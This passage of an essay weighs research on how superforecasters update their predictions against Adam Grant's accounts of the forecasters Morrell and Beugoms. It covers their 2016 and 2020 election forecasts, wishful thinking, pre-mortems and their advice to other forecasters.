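Updating often and making small changes seem to help in different ways. People who updated often were no more accurate than others in their first forecasts, but they were much more accurate in their last. They also knew more about politics and clicked on more news links. People who made small changes did no more visible work than others, but their first forecasts were more accurate, so they had less to correct.

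The good results therefore don't mean that forecasters should deliberately make smaller changes. When the researchers recalculated everyone's forecasts with each change made 30% smaller, accuracy got worse by up to 4%. Making the changes 20% to 30% larger improved accuracy by only 0.3%.

Grant writes that how often forecasters updated was the most important driver of their success, with about triple the predictive power of intelligence. Atanasov and colleagues' results don't support that ratio. When they considered habits and test scores together, update frequency predicted success about as well as fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems (0.060 against 0.064 on a common scale). The size of the changes was a stronger predictor than either, at 0.105. The ratio is therefore unsettled, though Grant attributes it to research by Tetlock and his collaborators, who may have measured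 updating or intelligence differently.

The link between how often people update their forecasts and how accurate they are is also weaker among superforecasters like Morrell. The researchers separately analyzed 175 superforecasters, who made an average of 5.1 forecasts per question, compared with 2.0 in the main group. These figures include the first forecast, so a typical superforecaster revised a forecast about four times and a typical volunteer once. The effect of frequency was a third smaller among superforecasters and no longer statistically significant, partly because there were fewer of them. Someone who already revises a forecast four times may gain little from a fifth revision. The advantage of making small changes was as strong as in the main group.

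The more recent *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) still lists the frequency and size of updates among the best predictors of accuracy, apart from accuracy itself, though it relies on earlier research for this.

Morrell's jigsaw image may be consistent with these findings, even though Atanasov writes in Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes* that sudden revelations make memorable stories but rarely describe how the best analytic minds revise their beliefs. Morrell was talking about reaching a conclusion different from the one she started with. If that happens before she enters a number, the researchers' data would show no update, only a good first forecast, and accurate first forecasts are what set the people who made small changes apart. No one has published Morrell's forecast histories, so readers can't check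 which pattern she follows.

### Her 2016 election forecast

Grant introduces Morrell and Beugoms as "two of the world's top election forecasters", but the only election forecast of Morrell's that he describes, that Hillary Clinton would beat Donald Trump in 2016, was wrong. He counts it among her biggest misses and blames desirability bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. By his account, she recognized that Trump could win, but her reluctance to see that as the likelier result kept her from predicting it.

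He doesn't give the probability she put on a Clinton win, so the size of her miss is unknown. A final forecast of 55% would have earned a Brier score of about 0.61, only a little worse than the 0.50 for saying 50%. A forecast of 70% would have scored 0.98, and one of 95% would have scored 1.81, close to the worst possible.

Even the exact number wouldn't show that she had judged badly. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, and a forecaster whose 70% favorites always won would be setting her probabilities too low. Atanasov and colleagues point out that the statistician Nate Silver gave Clinton about a 70% chance the day before this same election, and that nobody will ever know whether he was right.

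Trump's win is mild evidence that Clinton's real chance was 50% rather than 70%, because that result would be about 1.7 times as likely (0.5/0.3) at the lower figure. But one would need many of Morrell's forecasts to show bias, and would have to find that the outcomes she wanted happened less often than she predicted.

Grant's better evidence is about her state of mind. He interviewed her, and his description of her reluctance presumably comes from that, though he doesn't quote her on it. She didn't dispute the description when Good Judgment brought up the forecast, and she mentioned that she had worked on the 2016 election. She had a clear reason to hope for one result, but that doesn't show how much hope affected her forecast.

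### Beugoms's change of mind

Grant has much better documentation for Beugoms, a military historian who became a superforecaster in the project's first season. When Trump entered the race in 2015, Beugoms gave him a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. As Trump rose in the polls, Beugoms listed the pundits' reasons why he couldn't win and looked for evidence against them. He found that Trump was popular with all the main groups of Republican voters. By mid-September his forecast was above 50%, and in November he entered 68%, when Silver's estimate was 6%.

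Beugoms didn't want Trump to win, but he told Grant that he cared more about being the best forecaster, and that this kept him from becoming too attached to his first estimate.

It didn't work for the general election. Beugoms was still predicting a Trump victory in the spring of 2016 and kept to that forecast for two more months. By the summer he was losing sleep over the prospect, and he switched to Clinton. He later told Grant that he had switched to cope with an unpleasant forecast.

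Both forecasters ended up predicting a Clinton win, but the evidence of bias is much stronger for Beugoms, who abandoned an earlier forecast and has said his feelings were the reason. Nothing in Grant's account suggests that Morrell ever had Trump ahead.

The case also complicates Grant's argument for changing one's mind. Beugoms's switch to Clinton would look like open-mindedness in a count of how often people revise their forecasts, but he made it for a bad reason. The updating research can't show how common such switches are, because the tournament mostly left out American politics. Atanasov and colleagues note that a question about who will lead Zimbabwe is less likely to stir strong feelings in forecasters who mostly live in the United States.

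### Forecasting an election while working on it

Good Judgment asked Morrell what she had learned from 2016 that helped her in 2020. She replied that it may not be a good idea to forecast something one cares about passionately, especially while working to influence the result, but added, "I believed that before 2016." Grant's chapter might make the episode seem more of a conversion than it was, because she already knew the danger when she made the forecast.

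Morrell reasons that good forecasting takes a degree of objectivity that conflicts with whole-hearted commitment. Someone who cares deeply about an outcome and can affect it might do better to act than to predict, and should probably rely on someone else's forecast if they need one. Morrell did roughly this in 2020, when she put campaigning ahead of most of her election forecasting.

This is sensible advice for a campaigner, but she still needs to know which races are close enough for her effort to matter. If she overrates her own side, she may spend weeks on a hopeless race or neglect one her side is starting to lose. An outsider's forecast is less likely to be biased toward her side.

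Morrell hedged this advice with "maybe" and "probably", and there are two reasons not to make it a strict rule. Campaign workers may know things that outsiders don't, such as how many volunteers are turning up, so their forecasts could be useful to others even if they lean in one direction. Beugoms's forecast of the Republican nomination also shows that a person can dislike an outcome and still predict it.

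### Imagining that the forecast has failed

Shortly before Election Day in 2020, Good Judgment's professional superforecasters tried another defense against wishful thinking, called a pre-mortem. They imagined that their election forecasts had turned out wrong and tried to explain why. Treating a forecast's failure as a fact is meant to make its weaknesses easier to think of.

Morrell said she made no large changes to her forecast as a result. She later thought she should have taken the possibility of violence after the election more seriously, and she believed someone had mentioned it during the exercise. She didn't name an event, but she was presumably thinking of the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

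Beugoms didn't change his forecasts either. He told Good Judgment that he could have been wrong about Joe Biden's likely victory only if officials had suppressed votes in several battleground states or someone had overturned the results. In hindsight he would have been more cautious about the Democrats keeping control of the House of Representatives, because he should have expected higher Republican turnout than in 2018.

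Two people's recollections are too little evidence to show whether pre-mortems work. Researchers would need to compare many forecasts made before and after a pre-mortem, or with and without one. But Morrell's regret points to a specific weakness. If she remembers correctly, the exercise produced the right warning, and she gave it too little weight.

### Her advice to other forecasters

Morrell's main advice is to slow down and think carefully, as she does when she writes for an imagined reader. Beugoms similarly tells people not to trust their gut, and he has noticed that his own results get worse when he relies on snap judgments. He also writes down in advance what would make him change a forecast, so he doesn't become attached to it.

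Both describe their own habits, which nobody has tested separately. The closest evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project's one-hour training, which also taught people to average conflicting evidence instead of choosing the piece they liked. Trained forecasters were more accurate, and their changes to their forecasts were 12% smaller on average, although no one had told them to make small changes.

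Morrell suggests that a forecaster who is stuck cast "a really wide net" and imagine everything that could affect the outcome, including things that sound ridiculous. This could backfire if the forecaster gives every possibility serious weight. Atanasov warns against reading too much into details such as the yard signs in one's own town, and recommends asking how often the candidate who led in mid-October went on to win. A forecaster can combine the two approaches by starting from the historical rate and then asking whether any of the imagined possibilities is likely enough to change it. Morrell's experience in 2020 suggests that the second step is harder, since she had apparently already thought of violence after the election.
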